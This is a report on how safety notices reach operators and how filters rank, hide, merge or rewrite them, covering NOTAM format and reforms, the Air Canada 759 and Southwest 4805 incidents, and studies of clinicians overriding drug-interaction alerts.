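# AI Filtering of Safety Notices: What Gets Lost and Who Notices

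## Safety notices, their readers and the filters between them

A safety notice tells the operator of a system about a hazard or a changed condition. The operator is the person who has to act on the notice: a pilot, a doctor, a nurse, or a dispatcher, who plans an airline's flights from the ground. In aviation the standard form is the NOTAM, a coded official notice of a temporary change or hazard affecting flight, such as a closed runway or a crane near an airport. Hospitals use clinical alerts, which are warnings that software shows on screen while a doctor or nurse is working, for example when two drugs interact badly.

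Operators get far more notices than they can read with care. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the US NOTAM system, puts the yearly number of NOTAMs above 4 million (FAA, 2025). *NOTAM Reporting Guidance*, from the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), warns that a thorough reading takes so long that pilots rush and may miss something vital. So notices usually pass through a filter, which is any person, rule or AI system that decides which notices an operator sees, in what order and in what words.

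### One NOTAM, field by field

In April 2024 Dubai International Airport planned three short closures of one of its runways. The flight-tracking company's explainer, Flightradar24's *NOTAMs*, reproduces the notice, and the FAA's *ICAO NOTAM Format Example* gives the official meaning of the fields. (ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets the format.) Piece by piece, it reads:

- A1184/24 NOTAMN: notice 1184 of 2024, in series A. The last letter marks a new notice. An R there would replace an earlier notice and a C would cancel one.
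- Q): a coded line meant for computers. It opens with OMAE, the region of airspace. In QMRLC, MR stands for a runway and LC for closed. IV means that the notice concerns both instrument and visual flights. NBO marks it for immediate attention, for the pre-flight briefing and for flight operations, and A marks it as an airport matter. Then come default height limits (000/999), which have no bearing on a runway, and finally a map position with a radius of 5 nautical miles.
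- A) OMDB: Dubai International.
- B) 2404022130: the start, written as year, month, day, hour and minute in universal time. That is 21:30 on 2 April 2024.
- C) 2404302215: the end, 22:15 on 30 April.
- D) 02 16 30 2130-2215: the schedule. The closure applies only on the 2nd, 16th and 30th, from 21:30 to 22:15.
- E) RWY 12R/30L CLSD: the text itself. Runway 12R/30L is closed.

Item D is optional in the format, but without it this notice would describe a runway closed for four weeks rather than for 135 minutes in total. A critical notice is one that should change what a particular operator does on a particular occasion. This one is critical for a crew due to land at 21:45 on 16 April but clutter for a crew landing at noon the next day, so the notice alone is not enough to determine which it is.

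Pilots may never see the Q line. *NOTAM Decode*, a page on a pilots' website, shows a 2002 Heathrow notice beside the version in the pilots' briefing bulletin, which omits the Q line. The FAA says the line is for "automated filtering". One of its codes, purpose code M, is effectively an instruction to leave a notice out of the briefing. It marks miscellaneous notices that are available on request.

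Whoever issues the notice has limited control over the traffic, purpose and scope letters, because they are based on the five-letter code. *Item Q*, guidance from Europe's air traffic organisation, EUROCONTROL, calls for software to generate the whole line and for a person to be able to correct it. The codes are sometimes wrong, and Flightradar24 blames these errors for flight-planning software's inability to filter out irrelevant notices. A wrong code could equally cause the software to filter out a relevant notice.

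### One drug-interaction alert

A clinical alert interrupts a task. Suppose a doctor orders an anticoagulant (a blood thinner) for a patient who stopped taking a different one last week. The ordering software checks the new drug against the patient's medication list, finds the pair in a database of known interactions and opens a window before the order goes through. The window shows the two drugs, the possible harm (here, bleeding) and often advice, such as extra monitoring or a change of dose. The doctor can change the order or override the alert and proceed, typically after picking a reason from a menu.

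*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a nuisance alert for pairs of anticoagulants. The software looked back 14 days, so it flagged pairs that the patient was not taking together. The average override rate for this alert and one other frequent type was above 90%.

Clinicians complain that drug interaction alerts describe the drugs but not the patient. "We only know the two drugs here," one said in *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. Participants wanted the patient's history, other illnesses and test results on the same screen. They also wanted some idea of how likely harm was, since a "major" interaction might harm one patient in a hundred or one in ten thousand. *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* proposes replacing the severity grades in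 the underlying records with a management class, such as "Avoid Combination".

Overrides are recorded, but with little detail. In the 496 overrides covered by *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 44%. In 17% of overrides the prescriber promised to adjust the dose, and in 16% the patient had already tolerated the combination. Prescribers chose "other" in 98 cases and typed an explanation in only 18. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists much the same reasons for overriding interaction alerts.

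### From issuer to operator

A US NOTAM starts with whoever is responsible for what has changed, which for a runway is the airport's management. Under the FAA's *Notice to Airmen (NOTAM)* (2026), the order that governs the system, an authorised originator enters the notice into the NOTAM Service, which numbers it, stores it and forwards it to a message network. The network sends it to airlines and briefing companies. An airline's dispatcher may add notes before the crew opens the briefing package. A private pilot may read the notice on a briefing website or a tablet app.

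People filter notices at several points along this path. The US NOTAM Office may edit most notices that break the format rules, but it must not change their contents without notifying the facility that wrote them. If an edit changes the intent, the facility must cancel the notice and issue a new one. Dispatchers' notes are a looser filter. Australian Aviation's *Virgin crew ‘misinterpreted’ notices about closed runway section* describes a captain who misread such notes to mean that a Brisbane runway had no performance requirements, then dismissed the relevant NOTAM after looking at its headline.

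Pilots also filter notices themselves. According to Flight Safety Australia's *NOTAMs*, a pilot knew from the NOTAMs that runway 18 at Temora, Australia, was closed for works, but changed plans in the air and landed on it anyway.

Hospital alerts pass through their own chain. One company compiles the interaction database, another builds the record system, and some academic hospitals develop their own versions. For *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, an expert panel drawn from all these groups and from agencies that regulate medication use chose five criteria for deciding which drug pairs deserve an alert: severity, probability, clinical implications, patient characteristics and the evidence for the interaction. Pharmacists filter at the other end of the chain. In the system with the 14-day window, they reviewed doctors' overrides and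 sent the doctor a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases.

Rule-based software is old too. NAVBLUE's *FOMS Menu 147 NOTAM Q Codes Program*, a help page for flight-planning software, describes a program that finds a notice's Q-code, looks it up and inserts a plain-language translation. The page's example notice dates from 1993. British pilots can ask the national briefing service for notices by aerodrome, area, route or "narrow route". *Notices to Aviation (NOTAM)*, from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, recommends the narrow route option to save time.

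### Rank, hide, merge, rewrite

Human or machine, a filter can do four things to the notices that pass through it.

Ranking reorders the notices without removing any. The FAA order requires US notices to open with one of 20 keywords, such as RWY for runways or OBST for obstructions, so that people can sort and find them more easily. A program can use the keywords to put every runway closure above every crane. However, a reader with ten minutes won't reach a notice in 900th place.

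Hiding a notice takes it out of view, though the original usually remains in a database. Purpose code M hides notices, as does a narrow-route briefing or a pilot who switches off a category, such as obstacles, in an app.

Merging combines several notices into one. The 2002 Heathrow notice combined conditions at the source, using a single line for the loss of centreline, touchdown-zone and approach lighting during works on one runway. If an electrician repairs one set of lights before the others, the line is wrong about that set. The US order instead requires separate notices when one event affects several facilities or runways. This produces more notices, and a filter that merges them has to keep track of each one's times and exceptions.

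Rewriting replaces the source text with new words or places them above it. The program that NAVBLUE describes put its translations between slashes so readers could tell them from the original. Rewriting can also introduce errors. Even a Flightradar24 text written to teach people how to read NOTAMs gives the start of the Dubai notice as 20 April, when the digits mean 2 April. If the notice started on 20 April, two of its three closures would fall outside its dates.

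In this report, triage means ranking or hiding notices without changing their wording. A summary is the shorter or plainer text produced by merging or rewriting notices. Many tools combine these operations. Flight Safety Australia reports that the Australian app OzRunways has category filters, a star system for priority, and AI translation.

### Counting hits and misses

To clarify the terms with invented figures, suppose 10,000 notices reach a filter and 100 of them are critical for the operators concerned. The filter shows 1,000 notices, including 95 of the critical ones.

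| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |
| Hidden | 5 | 8,995 | 9,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of incoming notices that are critical, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of critical notices that the filter shows the operator, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. Precision is the share of the notices shown that are critical, here 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5%. The other 905 notices shown are false alarms, presented as important but needing no action.

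A miss is a critical notice that does not register with the operator, whether the filter dropped it or the operator overlooked it. The 5 hidden critical notices are misses, and if operators overlook another 10 of the 95 on their screens, there are 15. Recall reflects only the misses caused by the filter. At Gunnedah, also in Australia, a pilot who had read no NOTAMs taxied onto a closed runway and hit an excavation. That was a miss, although no filter was involved. The Temora landing was not a miss, because the pilot knew about the closure and disregarded it.

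A precision of 9.5% sounds dreadful, and most of the blame belongs to the base rate. Write *r* for recall, *b* for the base rate and *f* for the share of non-critical notices that the filter lets through (905 out of 9,900, about 9.1%). Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *r* and *f* stay the same and the base rate rises from 1% to 10%, precision rises to about 54%. The filter hasn't improved, but a larger share of the notices is critical. Even at a 1% base rate, the filter helps readers by raising the share of critical notices they see from one in a hundred to nearly one in ten.

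Real systems can have similar precision. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified medical action before the patient's next regular visit, a precision of about 9%. The other alerts gave the doctor nothing new to do, though some were right about the medicine and flagged problems the clinic was already dealing with.

Overall accuracy, which people tend to ask for first, is close to useless at base rates like these. The filter in the table classifies 9,090 of the 10,000 notices correctly, an accuracy of 90.9%, while a filter that hid every notice would be 99% accurate.

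The table's two kinds of error also differ in whether the operator sees them. Each of the 905 false alarms appears on a screen and takes a few seconds of someone's attention. Doctors complain about false alarms, and researchers can count them because every override rate is based on alerts that appeared and that somebody dismissed. Nobody dismisses or complains about the 5 dropped notices, because nobody sees them. An operator who reads all 1,000 displayed notices with perfect care still cannot tell whether the filter hid 5 critical ones, 50 or none. Finding out requires searching the 9,000 hidden notices, of which only about one in 1,800 is critical.

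The US NOTAM system, for example, automatically rejects any domestic notice longer than 20 lines. Under the FAA order, the system neither distributes a rejected notice nor stores it in the master file, so later queries will not find it either. Nothing on the list a pilot receives for the airport shows that a notice is missing.

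## What pilots miss when every notice reaches them

A system that delivered every notice to every pilot would have a recall of 100%, but pilots would still miss critical notices. At San Francisco in 2017 and at Portland, Maine, in 2024, airline crews had the notice of a runway closure in their briefing material and still made errors. It is fairest to compare a filter with crews like these, since no crew reads and remembers everything.

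### Air Canada 759

Just before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 from Toronto was approaching San Francisco with 140 people aboard. The controller had cleared it to land on runway 28R. On most nights the pilots would have seen two lit runways, 28L on the left and 28R on the right, but the airport had closed 28L for construction and switched off its lights. The pilots mistook 28R for 28L and the taxiway beside it for 28R, so they lined up with the taxiway, where four airliners were waiting to take off.

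The crew had received the closure notice in two documents. *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, gives the notice's exact place in both. The first document was the flight release, the package an airline gives its crew before departure. The closure was on page 8 of 27, under a "DESTINATION" heading printed on the page before. The abbreviations for "runway" and "closed" were in bold, and a red label marked the notice as new. At least two other notices on the page had the same label, and one of them repeated the closure in the international format.

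The second document, a text message with the airport's current weather and runway information, reached the cockpit at about 23:21. It was 14 unbroken lines of capital letters, with the closure at the end of line 8 and the start of line 9.

The first officer told investigators that he had done a "quick scan" of the NOTAMs in the release and could not remember seeing the closure. The captain remembered seeing it. In a later interview, he said the two pilots had discussed it at the gate but had not given it much weight, because they expected to land before the runway closed. But the flight was originally scheduled to land at 23:03, three minutes after the runway closed at 23:00, and it left the gate half an hour late. The NTSB found no evidence that the pilots reconsidered the notice once they knew about the delay. Both remembered reviewing the cockpit message, but neither remembered the closure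 in it.

The first officer probably never took in the notice. If the captain's memory was right, he read it, checked it against the timetable and set it aside before the timetable changed. Software can repeat that check whenever a flight is delayed, but a tired captain may not. This one had been awake for more than 19 hours by the time he landed.

The plane passed over the first waiting airliner, a United Boeing 787, at 100 feet. Two seconds later the pilots opened the throttles to abandon the landing, but the plane kept sinking and was only about 60 feet above the ground as it crossed the second airliner. The United captain had asked over the radio, "where is that guy going?" and then said, "he's on the taxiway". The crew of the second airliner switched on their lights as a warning. The Air Canada pilots said they did not hear the radio calls and abandoned the landing themselves because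 what they saw did not make sense to them. The controller ordered them to go around four seconds after they had opened the throttles.

A Delta crew that landed on 28R about four minutes earlier had also wondered which strip was which. But they knew that 28L was closed, and they checked their navigation display, which confirmed that they were lined up with 28R. The Air Canada crew lacked that knowledge and also the backup guidance, which the first officer had missed the step of tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing the notice. In all, nine planes flew this approach and landed normally between the closure and the incident. Some of their crews may have overlooked the notice too, but a crew that misses a notice and lands safely has little reason to report it. Incidents like this therefore can't be used to estimate how often pilots miss notices, though they can show how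 it happens.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the crew mistook the taxiway for the runway, because they had not reviewed the NOTAMs effectively and did not know about the closure. Contributing factors included fatigue, the crew's failure to tune the guidance, and Air Canada's "ineffective presentation" of the approach procedure and the NOTAMs. The NTSB noted that people remember the first and last items in a list better than the middle ones, and can miss a relevant item among less relevant ones. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on general memory research and on other pilots' reports of errors that they blamed partly on formatting. The investigation's own tests covered the plane's flight path and a cockpit warning system, so they did not show that a better layout would have helped this crew.

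The NTSB recommended that the FAA gather human factors experts to review how pilots receive flight information, publish guidance on organising and prioritising it, and work with airlines to put the guidance into practice. It also recommended more visible markings for closed runways, because it had concluded that notices alone did not reliably make pilots aware of a closure.

### Southwest 4805

On 25 June 2024, a Southwest Boeing 737 with 136 people aboard took off from Portland at about 05:43, on a runway that was closed until 05:45.

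According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, which does not yet name a cause, the crew's briefing packet contained 32 NOTAMs for Portland. One covered the weekday closure of runway 11/29, which the crew used in the 29 direction, and another covered the weekend closure. The pilots read the weekend notice, and the captain assumed it would list any other closure days. They did not see the weekday notice, which was underneath another application on their iPads, where they had set up five flight-related apps.

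AeroInside's *Southwest B737 at Portland on Jun 25th 2024* (2024) reproduces the weekday notice, whose key part reads "CLSD EXC XNG AND TAX THU FRI MON TUE WED 0230-0945". This means closed except for crossing and taxiing, on the days listed, between those hours. The list of days starts with Thursday, and the hours are in universal time, so a reader has to know that 09:45 is 05:45 in Portland. Even a crew with the notice on screen would have had to work out that it applied to them.

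The crew also didn't see the packet's contents page, which required crews leaving before 05:45 to call their dispatcher and get a briefing from the chief pilot on call about using the airport's other, much shorter runway. One of their apps listed runway 29 as the one to expect for morning departures. The airline's performance software then sent them take-off figures for runway 29, although it normally withholds the figures when a runway is closed. The crew could reasonably have taken the figures as a sign that the runway was open.

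Before taking off, the pilots saw a truck leave the runway and checked that the runway was clear. The truck's crew had been inspecting it. AeroInside reports that airport staff later asked the tower whether it could reach the plane that had just taken off over them.

The pilots missed part of the closure because the airport had split it into two notices and they found only one. The number of notices doesn't explain this well, since a crew can read 32. A filter that put all runway closures at the top would have placed the two notices together, and one that merged them could have shown a single line covering all seven days. But a filter that hid the second notice as a duplicate because it covered the same runway could have led to the same mistake the captain made.

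### Why issuers write so many

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, collects its members' complaints about NOTAMs every year. IATA's *Airline Feedback on NOTAMs* (2025) describes a "when in doubt, publish a NOTAM" attitude in some countries and airports. Its examples include a notice about a single failed light at a taxiway holding point and another about two failed lights in a row on a taxiway, which temporary lights had already replaced. ICAO's rules call for notices about major components of an airport's lighting. IATA would put a failed bulb in the airport's recorded information until someone replaces it. Airlines also sent in notices of more than 200 words, and IATA wants issuers to ask whether material of that length belongs in a NOTAM.

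An airport spends perhaps a few minutes writing a notice like this, and the time pilots spend reading it doesn't appear in the airport's budget. The first of the two lighting notices was due to run for about 45 days. Suppose the airport has 500 flights a day, two pilots read the notice for each flight, and each spends five seconds on it. With these invented figures, pilots would spend 62.5 hours reading about one light.

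An issuer can risk far more by leaving a notice out than by including it. If a plane hits something the airport knew about but did not announce, the airport will have to explain why. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, made this argument in a statement attached to the NTSB report on Air Canada 759. He wrote that "concerns about legal liability rather than operational necessity" lead the system to list every notice that could conceivably affect a flight, and that when a pilot then misses one, the pilot gets the blame. He added that people had been telling the FAA about the problem for more than 15 years, and that a 2012 law had given the agency one year to deal with it.

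This was one board member's opinion, and IATA represents the companies that have to read the notices. Neither measured how much of the volume comes from fear of blame, though the incentive is easy to see. Airports also have an innocent reason to publish so much, because they write for every crew that might arrive, in any weather and any type of aircraft. They can't know which crews could do without a notice, so someone further down the line has to decide.

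### Old notices under new numbers

Under ICAO's procedures, permanent information must move out of NOTAMs within three months and into a country's standing reference publications, and long-lasting temporary information must move into a supplement to its main aeronautical manual. Many notices stay in the system for longer. An international federation of aeronautical information associations, IFAIMA, counted them for the Asia/Pacific region together with ICAO's secretariat. IFAIMA's *Regional NOTAM Analysis* (2026) found 7,571 active notices on 1 May 2026 and classed about 488 of them, or 6%, as old. The five administrations with the most notices were:

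| | Active, May 2025 | Active, May 2026 | Old, May 2025 | Old, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,092 | 1,517 | 106 | 140 |
| Japan | 1,171 | 1,499 | 0 | 0 |
| India | 696 | 1,176 | 157 | 151 |
| Australia | 819 | 758 | 109 | 64 |
| Philippines | 498 | 513 | 85 | 57 |

Across the region, the number of active notices rose by 26% in a year while the number of old ones fell by 4%. Both changes are somewhat uncertain. ICAO had not updated its NOTAM database since late 2025, so the analysts worked by hand from national checklists, and this change of method could explain some of the rise. They also counted a notice as old only if it dated from 2025 or earlier. By ICAO's usual three-month standard, a notice from January 2026 was also old by May, so the 6% figure is an undercount.

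The count also misses some old warnings, because some administrations appear to replace their notices repeatedly so that they never count as old. IFAIMA's clearest example is a warning at Dhaka's airport about laser beams from an unknown source. It first appeared on 24 August 2021 and has continued through twenty successive NOTAMs, each with a new number. The one active on 1 May 2026 was issued that year, so it didn't count as old, although the warning had been in force for more than four and a half years. In the Philippines, a notice not to use a radio beacon that was awaiting a test flight went through nine numbers in two years.

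IFAIMA infers the motive from the pattern, and there may be more ordinary explanations. ICAO's procedures call for a replacement notice when a condition unexpectedly lasts more than three months, unless the issuer expects it to continue for more than another three. Nobody knows when an unidentified person will stop pointing a laser at aircraft, so an office could renew the warning each quarter in good faith, though that is harder to believe by the twentieth notice. Whatever the motive, a count of old notices can't show whether a country with none has cleared them out or reissued them under new numbers.

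A filter that relies on a notice's age has the same problem. If it labelled recently issued notices as new and moved older ones down the list, it would present the Dhaka lasers as news every few months. A long-running notice that kept its original number would move down, so the filter would favour offices that keep reissuing theirs. Age is also a poor guide to importance. The Portland closure had been in force for almost a week when the Southwest crew missed it.

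The software could instead trace each replacement back to the original notice. That works for the Dhaka warning because every replacement includes the number of the notice before it. It fails when an office publishes the same text again as a new notice. IATA found that one country had repeatedly done this with a list of obstacles near two runways, starting in September 2023, with no link between one notice and the next.

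Comparing the texts would catch that case, but it could also hide new obstacles. In November 2024, after more than a year without changes, the same list came out with three extra obstacles, one of them 308 metres from the end of a runway. A filter that recognised the text and hid it as a repeat would have hidden those obstacles too. The software has to compare the lists line by line and show the pilot the lines that changed. A different reference number doesn't always mean that an obstacle has changed. In IATA's other example, one of a pair of tower cranes got a different reference number while its position and height stayed the same.

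The coded fields aren't dependable enough to make up for this. IATA's examples include four codes for warnings about birds and other wildlife. One country used QXXXX, a catch-all code, for a notice that an instrument approach was unusable. Some airspace notices had no coordinates, or coordinates for only part of the affected area. Software that selects notices along a narrow route can't place these on the map, so it must either show them to everyone or risk hiding them from a crew flying through the area.

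### What the reforms change

ICAO launched a global campaign to improve NOTAMs and held webinars for it in 2021. The first phase targeted old notices. ICAO built a tool called the NOTAMeter, which sorts a country's notices into current (under three months), old (up to a year) and very old. This put pressure on countries to clean up, but they could also improve their figures by reissuing old notices. The possible gain for pilots is modest. If every country in the Asia/Pacific region had cancelled all the notices that IFAIMA classed as old in May 2026, the total would have fallen by 6%, after a year in which it had grown by 26%.

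The American reform deals mainly with reliability. The old US system dated from 1985, and its failure on 11 January 2023 led the FAA to halt all domestic departures for 90 minutes. The replacement, the NOTAM Management Service, began supplying notices to a first group of users on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation then planned to replace the old system in February 2026 and finish the whole transition by late spring (*U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Deploys Brand New ‘Notice to Airmen’*, 2025). The changeover came on 18 April instead. When the FAA announced that the first phase was complete, it still had to retire a second older system, the Federal NOTAM System, "later this year," according to Lynch's *FAA Completes First Phase of New Notam System*. Even so, the new service was in place before 2027, the date the FAA had earlier expected.

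In 2001 a Boeing 757 took off from a closed runway at Denver after a system failure had affected the availability of the closure notice. The crew didn't know the runway was closed, and a controller had cleared them for takeoff. A more reliable notice system could prevent a repeat, but it wouldn't have helped the crews at San Francisco and Portland, who had their notices.

EAA's *FAA's New NOTAM System Online April 18* (2026), a notice to members of an association of recreational flyers, said that users would see no initial change in how they get NOTAMs or how the notices look after the switch to the new system. NBAA (2026), which represents business aviation, also expected the transition to be "completely transparent to operators". According to the FAA's *NOTAM Management Service (NMS) FAQs*, the new service does not change the agency's NOTAM policy, so the rules for writing notices stay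 the same and an airport with a dead bulb has the same reasons to announce it as before.

The new service makes later improvements easier. It passes notices on in near real time, its interface can search, filter and sort them, and Lynch reports that it can handle future changes to their format. Better data would help the companies that build briefing software, including those now adding AI. None of this shows that pilots miss fewer notices. Neither the U.S. Department of Transportation announcement nor Lynch's report gives a figure for missed notices before or after the change, and IFAIMA's count measures how old notices are, not whether anyone read them.

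## Alert fatigue in hospitals and what happened when alerts were removed

Nobody knows how often pilots overlook a notice in their briefing. Hospitals can better estimate how often clinicians ignore alerts, because their software logs each alert and what the clinician did next. Researchers have used these logs to count hundreds of thousands of ignored alerts, and have checked some of them against patients' records. A few hospitals have cut the number of alerts and measured what followed.

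The usual explanation for ignored alerts is alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts after seeing many of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, pointed out that the term covers two mechanisms. One is overload, in which clinicians have too much to process and too little time to separate useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which a clinician heeds an alert while it is new and gradually stops responding as it keeps appearing. Some definitions assume desensitisation, including one quoted in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018), in which the doctor becomes "desensitized" to a particular type of alert.

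If alert fatigue comes from overload, a hospital should remove uninformative alerts or reduce clinicians' workload. If it comes from desensitisation, the hospital could keep the same number of alerts but replace old ones or change how they look.

### Overload or desensitisation?

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on records from January 2010 to June 2013 at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The sample covered 112 primary care clinicians: 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners. They received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a note that a patient was due a flu vaccine, and about 326,000 drug interaction and allergy alerts. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

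The team measured workload by counting each clinician's patients and visits, and measured the work's complexity by the number of alerts per visit and the number of other illnesses the patients had. There were more than a million alerts, too many to judge by hand, so the team used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. To test for desensitisation, they tracked month by month whether 46 clinicians became less likely to accept six newly launched reminders.

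Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference. Acceptance of the six new reminders also didn't show the steady decline that would be expected if clinicians were becoming desensitised.

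These results support overload more than desensitisation, but the drug alerts are weak evidence either way. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance had almost no room to fall. The estimated effect of repeated drug alerts was similar to that for reminders but too uncertain to rely on, and the test of desensitisation didn't cover drug alerts. Desensitisation does seem to happen with some alerts. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

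The finding about repeats also has several possible explanations. A doctor who dismisses the same alert for the same patient for the fifth time may be overloaded or may have stopped noticing it. The doctor may also have considered it properly the first time and have no reason to change the decision, which would not be fatigue. The logs can't distinguish between these explanations because they record clicks, not the doctor's reasons. Later writers have been less careful. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, define alert fatigue as progressive desensitisation and cite the work of Ancker and colleagues as evidence of a shift from analytical to heuristic decision-making, although that work did not measure such a shift.

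Whatever the mechanism, repeats look like the safest alerts to cut. They made up 26% of the typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts, and if repeats are hidden, the clinician still sees each alert the first time. The software would still have to show the alert again if the patient's condition changed, because a dose that was safe on Monday may not be safe on Thursday if the patient's kidneys have begun to fail.

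### How many overrides were right

Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. The higher rates suggest that the alerts are a nuisance, but they don't show that patients are in danger. If only one alert in ten is critical, a doctor who responds perfectly will override 90% of them.

Clinicians are right to override some alerts every time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that asks hospital doctors to verify a patient's home medicines. It appears if they open the process before the pharmacists have finished their part. Another alert, about suicide risk, relies on a diagnosis such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list rather than on the reason for the admission.

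Finding out how many overrides were right requires reading the patients' charts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports a chart review of 382 alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse set criteria for each kind of alert, then judged whether the alert suited the patient and whether the doctor who received it had responded well. They rated only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) as clinically appropriate, but found that 92.4% of the doctors' responses were appropriate.

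The doctors overrode 355 alerts, and a doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden 354. The totals were close because errors in one direction nearly cancelled out errors in the other. The doctors failed to follow 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts, but they also followed 8 that they should have dismissed. In another 6 cases, the reviewers couldn't decide whether the response was right.

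The 7.3% figure applies only to the 20 types of alert that Park and colleagues sampled, which excluded drug interactions. They chose types that doctors overrode often because they expected these to be less relevant. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were appropriate, and less about the doctors' responses. Only 28 alerts were judged appropriate, so changing a few judgements would shift the result noticeably.

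The chart review also showed that the log overcounted acceptances. Park and colleagues had deliberately included 182 alerts that the log counted as accepted because the doctor had dropped or changed the order. In many of these cases, the doctor prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. When the reviewers counted those cases as overrides, the number of acceptances fell by at least 155. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, had earlier applied rules to the log and found an override rate of 64% in the same department. The hospital changed its drug database between the two studies and the samples differed, so re-ordering can't explain the whole gap between 64% and 93%. But because of re-ordering, some published override rates are probably too low.

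*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied American primary care practices that had already removed unimportant interaction alerts. Clinicians accepted 40% of the remaining alerts, so by the usual measure this system worked much better than the one in Seoul. But when reviewers examined 496 of the overrides, they judged 158 (32%) to be inappropriate. Of these, 34 raised patients' risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 raised their risk of heart damage. In Seoul, only 15 of the 355 overrides (about 4%) went against an appropriate alert.

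The comparison is rough because the American reviewers took their sample from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and the two studies covered different kinds of alert. Still, it makes sense that overrides would be worse in a system with better alerts, because once a hospital has removed the false alarms, a larger share of the alerts clinicians dismiss will be critical.

Judgements of whether an override was appropriate vary even more than override rates. In the review of 23 studies, the share of interaction overrides that reviewers called appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but they applied rules their own team had written. Those rules often relied on the doctor's stated reason, such as "will monitor as recommended". According to Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug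 tolerance assertions*, doctors at their hospital in Alabama said that clinicians often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. A stated plan to monitor is therefore weak evidence that anyone monitored the patient.

Only five of the 23 studies looked at whether inappropriate overrides led to harm from drugs, and all five recorded an increase. Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in risk. However, Légat and colleagues found just one study that reported patient outcomes for allergy alerts, and in it harm from overrides was infrequent. These findings can both be true because most overrides are harmless and only a minority are dangerous.

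### Switching alerts off

One way to cut alerts is to grade them by severity and interrupt doctors only for the worst. Severity labels alone don't seem to change override rates much. American Medical News (2009) published figures for about 230,000 alerts from electronic prescribing systems. Doctors overrode 89.6% of the high-severity alerts, 92.7% of the moderate ones and 92.9% of the low ones. The systems had classed 63% of all the alerts as high severity, so the label was little use for picking out the ones that mattered. The pattern was similar at the Alabama hospital in 2023, where clinicians overrode 98.5% of allergy alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those for milder ones.

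Severity grades therefore make a difference only if the hospital hides the lower-grade alerts, and someone must decide which alerts can safely go. The obvious candidates are the ones doctors override most. Van der Sijs, Mulder and van Gelder found that 20 interaction alerts accounted for 76% of all interaction overrides, so switching those off would spare doctors many interruptions.

In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (2008), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues studied 24 interaction alerts that made up 72% of the interaction overrides in one month at a Dutch hospital. They showed the full text of each alert to 18 of the hospital's doctors and 6 of its pharmacists, and asked whether the hospital could turn it off everywhere without endangering patients. Most respondents wanted to turn some alerts off, but no alert had unanimous support for removal, and the most any received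 was 13 votes out of 24.

Their reasons explain the disagreement. Some said an alert was well known, but that depends on who is reading it. A cardiologist may be familiar with a drug pair that a junior surgeon has never encountered. Others said that staff already monitored the effect, for instance with blood tests, but monitoring differed between parts of the hospital. The clinicians were also more likely to favour removing an alert if people often overrode it, so their votes were partly tied to the habit that the researchers hoped to correct.

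This was a study of opinions, and the researchers did not remove any alerts or measure harm. The same is true of *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, which recommends turning off four alerts and refining the rules in 14 ways. It predicts that these changes would cut irrelevant alerts by 32%.

The best evidence on removing alerts comes from intensive care. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues report a randomised trial in nine Dutch units between September 2018 and September 2019. They tested software that showed alerts only for drug combinations that a national panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists considered high-risk or in need of extra monitoring. All nine units received this version, in a random order, so the researchers could compare patients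 treated before and after the change. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, including H. van der Sijs, published the trial protocol as *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*.

The trial avoided much of the disagreement in the 2008 study by limiting the decision to intensive care wards. Patients there are constantly observed, so a warning to watch for a slow change in blood pressure adds little.

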